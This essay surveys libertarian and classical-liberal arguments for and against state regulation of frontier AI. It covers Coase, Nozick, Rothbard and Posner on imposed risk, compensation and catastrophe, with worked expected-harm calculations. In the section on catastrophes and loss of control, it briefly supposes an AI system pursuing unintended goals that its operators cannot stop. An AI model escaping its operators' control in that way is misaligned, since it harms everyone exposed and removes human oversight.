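# Libertarian and classical-liberal arguments for and against state regulation of advanced AI

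## What libertarians and classical liberals believe about the state, harm and risk

Libertarianism and classical liberalism are closely related political traditions that favour private property, free markets and a state with few powers. People in both traditions disagree about whether the state should regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some want no new law, some want courts to award heavier damages, and some want a few rules aimed only at disasters. A small number think that liberty itself requires stopping the most advanced development. Since they share most of their premises, they disagree largely because they think differently about harm that has not happened yet and expect different things of companies, courts and officials.

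Libertarians believe that force is justified only, or almost only, to protect people and property. Classical liberals also want free markets and limited government, but they would let the state provide defence, courts and some public goods, such as a flood barrier that protects everyone behind it whether or not they have paid. People use both labels loosely. Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, called his column "The Libertarian" and his book on constitutional law *The Classical Liberal Constitution*. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, jokes in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* that "classical liberal" is mostly a name grown-up libertarians use to set themselves apart from adolescent ones.

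### The presumption of liberty

Both traditions start from the presumption that a person may do as she likes unless whoever wants to stop her can show a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) traces this presumption to John Locke, who thought people were naturally free to act "without asking leave", and to John Stuart Mill, who wrote that "the a priori assumption is in favour of freedom".

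One argument for putting the burden of proof on the objector is purely logical. Nobody can prove that an act is open to no objection, because the possible objections are endless. The objector has an easier task, since he only has to establish one. Similarly, an AI developer cannot prove that a model will never do harm, while a critic can at least try to demonstrate a particular danger. But putting the burden on the objector only settles who must provide the evidence. Much of the dispute over AI is about how much evidence is enough.

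Some defenders of the presumption base it on rights. Locke held that no one ought to harm another "in his life, liberty, or possessions", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes the core of the modern view as the claim that it is unjust to start using force against another person. Libertarians apply this to officials as strictly as to private citizens. On this view, neither a neighbour nor a ministry may padlock a man's workshop because they dislike what he might build there, unless he is attacking someone or is about to. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known statement of this position in academic philosophy.

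Others base the presumption on consequences. They think free societies do better because officials lack the scattered local knowledge that market prices bring together, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, and because officials face worse incentives. An official who writes a bad rule usually doesn't bear the loss, whereas a herder who overgrazes his own field does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes how public choice economists extend the point by assuming that politicians want re-election and bureaucrats want bigger budgets. These economists conclude that a wasteful policy can pass and last for decades when its costs are spread thinly across all taxpayers and its benefits go to a few.

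The two foundations recommend the same thing on most everyday questions, but they differ when the danger is enormous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a person's rights over her own body are absolute, nobody may scratch her finger even to prevent the destruction of the world. Someone who argues from consequences would allow the scratch, and would want to know how likely the destruction was and whether the scratch would prevent it. Few libertarians treat rights as this absolute, but the example shows why a theory built for assaults and thefts may need extra work before it can handle a small chance of an immense loss.

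### What each school lets the state do

Anarcho-capitalists would abolish the state and have private firms sell protection. Defenders of the minimal state accept only police, courts and an army, and think a government should not build even a public road. Classical liberals allow the state a larger role. Epstein would have it supply courts and infrastructure, regulate monopolies, levy taxes and take land for public use if it pays the owner. Hayek (1945) argued against central planning in *The Road to Serfdom* but accepted compulsory sanitary standards and limits on working hours as compatible with competition.

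Classical liberalism can accommodate safety rules that bind people in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most nineteenth-century classical liberal economists supported the licensing of professionals, banking regulation, and health, safety and fire rules. Stricter libertarians regard these positions as mistakes. In *Hayek's Road to Serfdom*, the economist Walter Block called Hayek "lukewarm, at best" in his support for capitalism and complained that Hayek had no fixed principle, such as a ban on aggression, to limit the state intervention he would accept.

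### Harm to outsiders, before and after the fact

Part of Block's 1996 criticism of Hayek concerns the *externality*, a harm that an activity does to people who did not agree to bear it. The usual example is factory smoke that dirties a whole street's washing. Hayek thought that competition fails when the damage done by someone's property cannot be confined to that property, and that the authorities then have to regulate directly. Block replied that the idea has no natural limit. If the state may act because national defence benefits people who have not paid for it, it may also subsidise window boxes, soap and smiles, which please strangers too. This reply has some force against subsidising things that benefit others, but much less against regulating smoke or poison, because even the strictest libertarians already want the law to stop damage to other people's bodies or goods.

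The law can deal with such damage before or after it occurs. *Ex ante regulation* sets rules that people must meet before any harm occurs, as when a restaurant has to pass a kitchen inspection before it opens. *Ex post liability* is a duty, enforced by courts after a harm, to compensate the injured, such as a driver's duty to pay for a garden wall he knocks down. Courts can apply different standards of liability. Under *negligence*, a person pays only if he failed to take reasonable care, so a shop that leaves oil on its floor all day must compensate a customer who slips on it. Under *strict liability*, a person pays even if he took reasonable care, so a man who keeps a tiger must compensate anyone it mauls, however strong the cage was.

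Two broader attitudes to new technology go with these tools. *Permissionless innovation* is the rule that people may try a new technology without prior approval unless someone shows serious harm. This rule let anyone with a computer put up a website. Under the *precautionary principle*, the state restricts a technology until its makers show that it is safe, as it does with new medicines. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, describe a milder version, in which governments facing a possible catastrophe should act decisively without waiting for scientific certainty. They object that a principle based on uncertainty gives officials little idea of what specifically to regulate. A libertarian would add that the principle reverses the presumption of liberty.

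Epstein sees the treatment of uncertain dangers as one of the key differences between the two schools. He wrote in 2014 that hard-line libertarians rely on compensation after the event and have no programme for stopping dangerous conduct beforehand, whether by private injunction or public rule. Classical liberals instead try to limit the combined losses from two kinds of error, stopping harmless conduct and allowing harmful conduct. They will often find that government has moved "too soon, too hard, or too far", but they do not rule out government action before harm occurs.

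Epstein is a party to this dispute and overstates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says self-owners have a right of prior restraint against someone who is about to violate their rights, so even a strict libertarian may grab the arm of an attacker raising an axe. It is harder for libertarians to decide whether to restrain someone who only makes a disaster slightly more likely for a very large number of people.

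### Bargaining over harm

Free-market economists also argue that the people involved in an externality can often settle the matter themselves. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the classic source for this argument, Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land, where a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops each year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he will keep that steer only if it earns him more than $3 beyond its other costs. If the law doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give the steer up, so keeping it still costs him $3 in forgone payment. As long as the rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the law affects who pays but not how many cattle the rancher keeps.

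Coase also argued that preventing harm to one party harms the other. In his example, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Protecting the doctor would hurt the confectioner, so the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm. Opponents of AI regulation reason the same way when they count the medicines and economic growth that would be lost through delay.

Coase stressed, however, that bargaining is seldom free. People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them what is on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Two neighbours can manage that, but a town affected by smoke mostly cannot, and Coase thought direct regulation could well do better than the market in such cases. Epstein similarly argues that when pollution comes from many sources and reaches many victims, suing case by case costs more than it achieves, and well-made rules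 control the damage more cheaply. A frontier AI developer whose model might help someone start a pandemic will not reach a contract with everyone at risk, because it would have to bargain with several billion people, most of whom have never heard of the company and any of whom could hold out for a better price.

Coase warned that state intervention can make things worse at great expense, because government administrators are fallible, face political pressure and have no competitor to check them. He argued that doing nothing sometimes costs the least. He believed that economists generally overrated regulation, but admitted that this belief did not establish where the limits of regulation should lie. He thought only patient study of how markets, firms and governments handle particular harms could establish that.

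### Ordinary harms, catastrophes and loss of control

How well any of these tools works for AI depends on the harm. A swindler might clone a daughter's voice to empty her father's bank account, or a chatbot might falsely call a named man a criminal or give a patient the wrong dose. In these ordinary cases, a victim can sue over a limited loss, and the law of fraud, defamation and negligence predates computers. Most free-market writers see no need for a special AI statute here. Ball, who opposes nearly all AI regulation, expects existing law and private problem-solving to deal with most such harms. Yet in Hyperdimensional he calls existing law often confusing, overbroad or outdated, and he especially dislikes judges and juries second-guessing the design of algorithms. So writers who agree that ordinary harms need no new statutes still have some disagreement about how far to trust the courts.

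*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or trillions of dollars in damage. It can arise from misuse, such as when a person uses an advanced AI system to launch cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, or to develop a biological weapon. Ball believes that AI systems that might enable such cyberattacks already exist and that the biological danger will probably follow soon, and this is the only area in which he wants the state to act. He writes in Hyperdimensional that libertarians have mostly denied that the risk exists. He is criticizing them on this point, though he shares most of their other opinions.

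An AI system could also cause a catastrophe by pursuing something its operators did not intend and could not stop. Ball's use of "catastrophic" excludes this case. The most extreme risk is *existential risk*, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. Ball is sceptical of this risk and opposes pauses and bans on development, while advocates of a halt treat it as the central fact.

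The difference between misuse and loss of control matters more to libertarians than to most people. They can apply a theory of rights to misuse because it involves a human aggressor, though it is unclear how far the toolmaker is responsible for what the aggressor does. When a system escapes control, there may be no aggressor, only a company that risked other people's lives, and nobody could sue it after an extinction.

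### Four positions

The free-market answers to all this fall into four groups.

| Position | Before any harm | After a harm | What its supporters have to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and existing law are enough | No rules written specially for AI | Ordinary law of fraud, contract and negligence | Developers have reason enough to be careful, or the catastrophic risks are small |
| Heavier liability | Little beyond, perhaps, a duty to insure | Larger damages, often under strict liability | The prospect of paying changes what developers do today |
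| Narrow regulation | A few duties on frontier AI developers, for catastrophic risks only | Ordinary law for everything else | Officials can keep to a narrow task |
| A halt or a cap | A legal limit on how far development may go | Not much, since it may be too late | Loss of control is likely enough to count as a threat against everybody |

These positions overlap. For instance, Ball's version of narrow regulation relies on *private governance*, meaning standards and checks that private bodies run with or without legal backing. He hopes these bodies would keep the state at a distance from developers.

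A person's school also doesn't determine which row she belongs in. A strict libertarian who believed that a particular training run endangered everyone could call for a halt to it as self-defence. A classical liberal who accepts fire codes and banking rules might still oppose an AI regulator because he expects AI companies to capture it.

People move between the rows mostly according to how they answer three practical questions. The first is whether courts and insurers can deter a catastrophe, given that no company can pay out more than it owns. The second is whether developers will restrain themselves while their mistakes are still survivable. Winter and Bullock grant that these companies have strong reasons to avoid a disaster that would ruin their reputations and bring regulation, but they also see competitors pushing one another to move fast and spend too little on safety. The third question,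 which comes from Coase, is whether the state, with its own ignorance and appetite for power, would do any better.

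## When imposing a risk on others violates their rights

Before asking how well courts, companies or officials prevent disasters, a libertarian has to decide whether anyone may use force against someone who has endangered others without hurting anyone. Shooting a neighbour is aggression, unlike planting roses next door. Cleaning a loaded gun beside his open window is harder to classify, because it will probably do him no harm but could kill him. Training an AI model that has a small chance of causing mass death is hard to classify for the same reason.

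Much of the philosophical debate goes back to "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", the fourth chapter of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick was answering anarchists. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, recounts how Roy Childs wrote to Ayn Rand in 1969 that her minimal state contradicted her own ban on initiating force. Childs argued that if the state shuts down a rival firm that sells protection, it uses force on people who attacked no one, but if it leaves the rival alone, it gives up its monopoly and is no longer a state.

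Nozick's reply depends on risk. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought people who enforce their own rights in their own way expose everyone nearby to open conflict, or at least to the fear of it. The dominant protection firm may therefore forbid private enforcement, but it must compensate the people it restricts. This argument requires a general account of when risk alone justifies a ban.

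### Allowing everything and banning everything

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her that others may cross if she consents. He then considers a rule that lets anyone cross without her consent if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave her no worse off than if they had not crossed.

One problem with this rule is that culprits sometimes escape. Let *p* be the chance of capture and *G* the gain from escaping. Let *C* be the compensation, *D* the distress of arrest and trial, and *E* the cost of catching and trying the culprit, all of which he bears if caught. Deterrence looks weak when *p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) is less than (1 − *p*) × *G*. Suppose a thief gains $1,000 when he escapes and loses $3,000 when caught, and the police catch him one time in ten. His expected loss is $300 and his expected gain is $900, so he will keep stealing unless the law adds a penalty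 to the compensation.

The rule of crossing first and compensating afterwards also sets an unfair price. If one farmer would pay up to $500 to use another's field for a day, and the owner would accept anything above $100, they would normally bargain to a price in between. Under the rule, the owner always gets $100 and the other farmer keeps all the benefit.

Nozick argues that compensating victims is not always enough, because some acts also frighten people who are never harmed. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and won $2,000 in court might think the victim lucky. But if a stranger told him that he might break his arm next month and would pay him $2,000 if he did, the man would spend the month afraid. The stranger would compensate the people whose arms he broke, but nobody would compensate the others he had frightened. Not every violation causes this kind of fear. Someone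 who knows that a stranger may take his car, and will pay for all the inconvenience, may not worry much. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in stopping acts that people fear even when they are sure of compensation.

Finally, there are injuries that no payment can compensate for, and death is the obvious candidate. A rule that allowed such injuries "provided compensation is paid" would in practice ban them, since nobody could meet the condition.

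A ban on every crossing without prior consent would be just as hard to live with. Even careful people have accidents, so they would live under the threat of punishment for crossings they never intended. Often people can't ask for consent in advance because they don't know who the victim will be. A railway company may be fairly sure that its trains will kill someone over the next thirty years, but it can't negotiate with him today.

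Nozick adds that a mine or a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as being forced to play Russian roulette with a revolver that has enough empty chambers. People allow the railway and stop the game because they value railways more. Somebody has to make that judgement for everyone, but in a world without government no one has the authority. The same problem arises when many people each take a risk too small to worry anyone, but the total risk is alarming. Banning all these acts would be stricter than necessary, since allowing a few would do little harm, but choosing which ones to allow requires a central body or a mechanism that Nozick admits nobody has described.

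### The missing threshold

If some risks violate rights and others don't, a theory of rights should include a way to tell them apart. Nozick considers a rule based on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a risk violated rights when its expected harm was above $10. A one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a $20,000 car would violate the owner's rights, because its expected harm is $20. A one-in-ten-thousand chance would not, because its expected harm is $2.

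Nozick rejects this rule because the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. The threshold for risks would then have to be an expected loss of a penny. A one-in-a-million chance of doing $10,000 of damage reaches that threshold, and almost any drive to the shops would exceed it. He writes that it is "difficult to imagine a principled way" for the tradition to draw the line. In a footnote he wonders whether a better theory would sort risky acts by something other than probability, but adds that nobody has produced a satisfactory one.

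Without a threshold for when a risk violates rights, Nozick compares three policies for a risky act. A community could ban it, allow it if the person compensates those he hurts, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, hurt or not. Nozick considers the third policy, which was later proposed for AI developers, the fairest but enormously cumbersome. He also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to exchange ordinary risks, so that each may drive past the other's house. Nozick objects that a child who dies in the first years of such a scheme has borne the risks without receiving the benefit.

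Compensating only people who are injured costs much less to administer than compensating everyone put at risk, but it gives nothing to those who are killed. Nozick proposes that the culprit pay the victim's estate, and that people be allowed to sell their right to that payment while they are alive. A company could buy thousands of these rights at a price reflecting the chance of a payout. Each person would then get some money now for a risk that will probably never harm him.

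Some people can't pay for the harm they might do and haven't insured against it. Nozick thinks a society that punished every uninsured risk would hardly be free, but it also seems wrong to him that "some have to bear the costs of others' freedom". He imagines an epileptic who might drive all his life without hitting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive for their own safety, Nozick says, they must make up the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. Under his *principle of compensation*, those who gain security from a ban on an act that only might do harm must compensate the people it disadvantages.

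The compensation principle is a useful check on needless interference. If a driving ban is worth less to the people it protects than it costs the driver, they won't be willing to compensate him, and he keeps his licence. But Nozick requires no compensation for stopping someone from playing Russian roulette on others, or for stopping a manufacturer from using an efficient new process that might endanger the neighbourhood. The manufacturer gets nothing because he has other profitable ways to make a living. By the same reasoning, an AI company would get nothing if a ban stopped one dangerous project but left it plenty of other business. This would also remove the check, because people who didn't have to pay for the ban would have no reason to weigh its benefits against the company's losses.

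Critics have attacked Nozick's whole argument. In his 1978 MIT doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Joshua Rabinowitz called Nozick's treatment of risky but non-aggressive acts "radically mistaken" and blamed his method of starting from a world without government. Warren argues that Nozick relies on restricted rights rather than absolute ones without saying so, and that his failure should make believers in natural rights doubt that any state is justified.

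Nozick anticipates the objection that people either have a right to forbid a risky act, and so owe no compensation for forbidding it, or have no such right and should leave it alone. He answers that people may have a right to forbid an act only if they compensate the person they stop. This position is coherent, but it is very different from the simple rule against starting force, and it still doesn't settle how dangerous an act must be before the right exists.

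### Rothbard's overt act

The economist Murray Rothbard, the best-known anarcho-capitalist, avoided probabilities. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he argued that nobody may use force against another person until that person has begun an overt act of aggression or threatens one immediately. He would allow force against a man who points a gun, but not against one who frowns from across the street. He quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who says the act must be more than "risky" and done with the specific intent to commit a crime. Under this test, nobody may stop a careless person in advance, even if he endangers a whole town.

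Rothbard tells people who feel exposed that life is always risky and law can only move the risk around. If people must wait for an attack to begin before using force, they are less safe from attackers but safer from nervous neighbours who might shoot them in supposed self-defence. Rothbard thinks risk is subjective, so one person's risk can't be compared with another's or added to it, and he calls the idea of an overall social risk meaningless.

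Rothbard would hold an aggressor strictly liable for an injury, but only if the victim proves beyond reasonable doubt that this particular defendant caused it. Statistical evidence would not be enough. In his view, a higher rate of lung cancer among smokers doesn't establish that smoking caused any particular cancer. Emitting invisible pollutants or low-level radiation would therefore stay lawful until someone proved that it had injured him.

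He also limits who can sue and who can be sued. Only the victim, his heirs or someone who has taken over the claim may sue, and a class action can't bind anyone who hasn't joined it. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if he ordered it. A car's owner, not its manufacturer, is liable for its exhaust. By analogy, a company that released an AI model would owe nothing to the victims of a customer who used it to attack them.

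Rothbard concluded that every safety regulation is illegitimate. A building code, for instance, imposes costs on builders whose buildings have never fallen down. *Addressing Air Pollution Through Property Rights and Nuisance Law* (Ritter and Block, 2023) takes a similar approach to air pollution, treating it as a kind of trespass for property law to handle rather than as a market failure.

This theory has an advantage over Nozick's, because a person can usually tell in advance whether he is breaking the rule, and officials can't punish him for a danger they have mostly imagined. But Rothbard's theory still relies on probability. A man who points a gun may be bluffing and hasn't yet fired, but his target is allowed to shoot first because an attack looks likely and imminent. If Rothbard answers that the gunman's intent matters, he has to explain why a quarry owner may set off explosives beside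 a full school as long as he doesn't intend to hurt the children.

Rothbard's treatment of small nuisances has a similar weakness. He complains that the "reasonable man" of negligence law is vague and subjective, then says that only "excessive noise, however vague the concept" should count as a wrong. A post on Econlib makes this kind of objection to his earlier book *For a New Liberty*. If a person's breath contains too little carbon dioxide to be aggression, a factory owner can say the same of his chimney. Both are claiming that their emissions are reasonable, and libertarian principle has no clear way to judge between them.

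### Shrinking the danger

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, David Friedman (1995), an anarcho-capitalist economist who argues mainly from consequences, illustrates the difficulty with extreme cases. He starts with a powerful laser aimed at a neighbour's front door, which obviously invades the neighbour's property, then turns down the power until the beam is no brighter than a torch. If owners have absolute control over what enters their land, anyone who can see a lamp in the house opposite could have it switched off.

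He does the same with probability. If someone points a six-chambered revolver with one bullet at a man's head, almost everyone agrees that the man may knock it away before the trigger is pulled. With a million chambers, the danger is the same in kind but far smaller, and a ban on all risks of that size would ground every aeroplane, since any flight might crash into someone's house. A libertarian can reply that only significant risks count, but to decide which risks are significant she has to weigh consequences, which absolute rights were supposed to make unnecessary.

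In *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985), the philosopher Peter Railton argues that Locke's natural rights, usually associated with leaving business alone, have quite different implications for pollution. A factory's neighbours never agreed to breathe its fumes, so a strict reading of their rights would shut down a great deal of industry. A defender of Lockean rights can loosen them enough to keep the factory open, but then she can no longer say that rights settle the matter without any balancing. Railton also doubts that Lockean theories can give an adequate account of risk at all.

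One possible solution is to consider how a person behaves as well as the odds of harm. In *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, Lercher (2007) defends a right against risks that others impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally, and a liberty to act in ways that impose no such risk. This would permit careful driving but not drunk driving, even though either might kill someone. It is the sort of theory Nozick hoped for in his footnote, and it matches what courts already do. It still requires a threshold, though, because a court deciding whether a chemist was negligent has to ask how likely an explosion was and how many people lived nearby.

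Consent narrows the problem a little. *Imposed Risk Controversies*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, distinguishes risks that people agree to, as employees and customers do, from risks imposed on them across a property line. It defines imposed risks by a flow of energy from one place to another, which fits a bursting boiler better than a leaked recipe for a virus. The distinction still helps, because an AI company's engineers and customers may have agreed to some danger from its products, while a farmer on another continent hasn't.

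### Eight thousand expected deaths

If an act exposes each of the world's 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. That number is the same whether the risks are independent or everyone shares a single risk.

Independent risks might come from a new chemical that spreads everywhere and kills one person in a million, more or less at random. The death toll would almost certainly fall within a few hundred of 8,000. A common risk might come from an experiment that has one chance in a million of killing everybody and otherwise does nothing. (An asteroid heading for Earth would also be a common risk, but nobody imposes it.)

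| | Independent risks | One common risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 999,999 in 1,000,000 |
| People left to sue if anyone dies | Almost everyone | Nobody |

The expected-harm rule that Nozick considered and rejected treats the chemical and the experiment alike, because it measures the danger to each person separately, and that danger is the same in both cases. Wherever the threshold is set, either both acts violate everyone's rights or neither does.

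The cases differ when the law relies on compensating the injured. If courts valued a life at $10 million, the maker of the chemical would owe about $80 billion. It could foresee this and would go ahead only if the chemical were worth more. The experimenter would owe nothing if the experiment went well, and if it went badly, no one would be left to pay or collect damages. Liability therefore gives him no reason to be careful beyond his wish to stay alive.

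Nozick's market in posthumous claims fails in the same way. A company would buy a claim arising from the chemical because it expects to still exist to collect, but it would offer nothing for a claim that falls due only when its own staff, the courts and the banks have all disappeared. Of Nozick's two compensation policies, only paying everyone exposed still works, because they are paid before the experiment. His remark that no payment can compensate for some injuries points towards a ban, but he doesn't say whether it applies to a small chance of such an injury.

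His argument from fear is weak against a single experiment, since few people fear a one-in-a-million risk. It is stronger if others follow. Ten thousand such experiments would carry roughly a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, although each would add almost nothing to the risk. Fried's swap of ordinary risks also looks much less attractive here. People who let one another drive accept a small danger for a large convenience, but few would want to give every competent laboratory the right to risk human extinction in return for having that right themselves.

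Rothbard would allow both acts, since neither involves an overt attack, and he would dismiss the figure of 8,000 as a sum of things that can't be added. Once the chemical had killed people, their heirs could sue, but they might well lose. Tens of millions of people die every year, and 8,000 extra deaths scattered among them would be undetectable unless the chemical left a distinctive trace. Even then, each family would have to prove its own case. His theory offers no remedy at any stage against the worst outcome, because the experiment wouldn't count as aggression before it went wrong and nobody would be left to sue afterwards.

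Rothbard says that when a court is unsure, it is far better to let an aggressive act slip through than to coerce an innocent person. That rule is humane in burglary trials, where a mistake frees one thief who may well be caught next time, but it is much harder to defend when the act could kill everyone.

Not everyone will think the common risk is worse. The maker of the chemical can be practically certain that he will kill thousands of people, and the experimenter that he will kill no one, so someone who thinks of rights mainly as a ban on killing could reasonably object more to the chemical. Someone who counts only expected deaths will be indifferent between the two. Ranking the experiment as worse requires a further belief, such as that extinction also destroys everything later generations would have had, or that a society should be especially wary of mistakes it can't correct.

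The principle of "no aggression" implies "no regulation" only with an extra premise about risk. Rothbard explicitly held that danger without an overt act never justifies force, and his case against building codes depends on that premise. A person could reject it and keep the rest of libertarianism, including self-ownership, private property and a deep distrust of officials. She could then accept a rule against a sufficiently dangerous experiment as defence of the people it threatens. If she treated every risk as aggression, however, she would have to let her neighbours stop her from lighting a stove.

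She would also need to know how large the risk is. She could estimate a railway's risk from accident records, but there are no such records for a disaster that has never happened, and informed people may disagree wildly about its likelihood. If their estimates for one experiment ranged from one in a hundred to one in a billion, the expected deaths would range from 80 million to eight. With a range that wide, she might not know whether to stop the experiment even if she had settled every question about thresholds and compensation.

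## How free-market thinkers argued about earlier catastrophic dangers

Long before AI, free-market writers argued about disasters that had few or no precedents, including reactor accidents, global famine, a physics experiment gone wrong and asteroid strikes. Most of them thought people should keep experimenting and deal with problems as they arose, but one founder of the economic analysis of law used that field's methods to argue for more government.

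### Wildavsky on trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with danger. *Anticipation* means a central authority predicts a danger and tries to prevent it. *Resilience* means people keep enough money, skill and variety in reserve to recover from dangers they didn't foresee. For example, banning a suspect drug is anticipation, and a drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience.

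Wildavsky usually preferred resilience because people are bad at predicting which danger will come. A town that spends its whole safety budget on a sea wall has little left if the next disaster is a fire. Hospitals, savings and spare lorries would help in a flood or a fire.

He used the phrase "trial without error" for the demand that people prove a thing safe before trying it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, a free-market summary of his ideas, contrasts this with the ordinary way people become safer, by trying things, making mistakes and learning from them. People who have to know how a trial will end before starting it can never start, so they never discover its benefits, which may include protection against some other danger.

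Wildavsky also thought that wealth makes people safer. As the Institute explains, richer people eat better, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. A safety rule that makes people poorer can therefore cause deaths, and Wildavsky's minimum test was that a rule should save more people than it kills. For example, if a rule costs $1 billion and saves 20 people, but one person dies for every $25 million that households lose, the rule causes 40 deaths. Some real rules cost far more per life saved. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005) gives American figures ranging from $100,000 per death prevented for unvented space heaters to $92 billion for two weedkillers in drinking water.

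This test is much easier to pass when the danger is extinction. If the same $1 billion rule reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in 100 million, it would save 80 lives on average in a world of 8 billion people, twice the 40 deaths it would cause. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so almost any rule could pass if its supporters chose a convenient number.

Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes use anticipation to prevent large harms, according to Contemporary Thinkers, an online guide to his work. He chose between anticipation and resilience based on how well people could predict a danger and whether they knew what to do about it. Anticipation suits measles, which people can predict and know how to prevent by vaccinating children. He recommended resilience where people could not predict a danger and did not know how to deal with it.

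Ten years before his 1988 test, Wildavsky had mentioned another reason to act in advance. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described people who see their situation as so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they couldn't recover. This advice conflicts with the 1988 test when a danger is both unpredictable and impossible to recover from. Under the test, resilience is the better strategy because nobody knows what to prevent, but resilience doesn't help when recovery is impossible.

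### Simon's bet with Ehrlich

The best-known contest between a free-market optimist and a forecaster of catastrophe was about metals. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon believed that higher prices tend to relieve scarcity, because they reward anyone who finds more of a material, uses less of it or invents a substitute.

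In 1980 Julian Simon invited Paul Ehrlich to bet on the future prices of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made an imaginary purchase of $200 of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. Simon took the riskier side, because he could win at most $1,000 but his possible loss had no limit. In 1990 Ehrlich posted him a cheque for $576.07. All five metals had become cheaper in real terms, although the world's population had grown by about 800 million.

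Simon was partly lucky in the dates of the bet. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski calculated in *Luck or Skill?* (2010) that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900. The bet is still good evidence against Ehrlich's prediction that growing populations would soon run short of materials. It is also a reason to discount confident predictions of disaster, though it doesn't show by how much.

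The bet between Simon and Ehrlich over resource prices offers very little evidence about sudden disasters. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, accepts that the pessimists of the 1970s underestimated how markets respond to scarcity, but points out that some catastrophes come without gradual warning. The price of copper rises as copper runs short, but an undiscovered asteroid affects no prices as it approaches. Simon and Ehrlich also could not have settled a similar bet on human extinction, because neither would be alive if the pessimist were right.

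### Posner's price for the end of the world

Richard Posner was a federal appeals judge and one of the founders of law and economics, a school of thought that often cautions against regulation. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he argued that governments were doing too little to prevent global disasters. He compared the yearly cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent in an average year. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) applies this method to a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. The average is 2,500 deaths a year, which easily justifies sirens and public education but wouldn't usually justify moving everyone away from the coast.

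His most striking example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where physicists smash gold nuclei together. A few people worried that a collision might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle that could turn ordinary matter into more of itself. In the worst case, it would convert the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. Most experts considered this extremely unlikely.

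Posner first calculated whether the collider would be worthwhile if it posed no danger. According to Stone, he used a cost of $600 million to build it and about $130 million a year to run it for ten years. Posner discounted later costs and benefits by 3 per cent a year, which brought the running costs to $1.1 billion and the total to $1.7 billion. He guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion after the same discounting. This gave the collider a net benefit of $400 million.

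He then estimated the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. He doubled the 6 billion people alive at the time as a crude allowance for future generations, and valued each life at $50,000. He chose a very low value per life to show that precautions could be worthwhile even then. Wiener notes that the US government was using about $7 million per life to assess health rules.

For the sake of argument, Posner assumed that the chance of disaster was 1 in 10 million a year. Multiplying that by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or, after discounting, about $500 million over the ten years. This raised the total cost to $2.2 billion, $100 million more than the benefits.

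The table repeats his calculation with probabilities ten times higher and ten times lower.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss per year | Expected loss over ten years, discounted | Benefits minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $600 million | $5.1 billion | −$4.7 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $60 million | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $6 million | $50 million | +$350 million |

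The benefits and costs are equal at a yearly risk of about 1 in 12 million, so even a small reduction in Posner's assumed probability reverses his answer. The physicists couldn't estimate the risk anywhere near that precisely. Parson's *The Big One* (2007) reports that a team at the European laboratory CERN put the upper limit at 1 in 500 million a year, while Brookhaven's own team put it at 1 in 500,000. The discounted loss is about $10 million at the CERN limit and $10 billion at the Brookhaven limit. The real risk could be far below either limit, or zero. George Brandenburg, who directed Harvard's high-energy physics laboratory, told The Harvard Crimson that he didn't believe any accelerator posed such a risk.

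The value of a life makes just as much difference. At $2 million a life, which Posner used for asteroids, the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 500 million a year, the same as CERN's upper limit. The physicists may also have made a mistake, and even a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error in their argument may matter more than the tiny probability they calculated.

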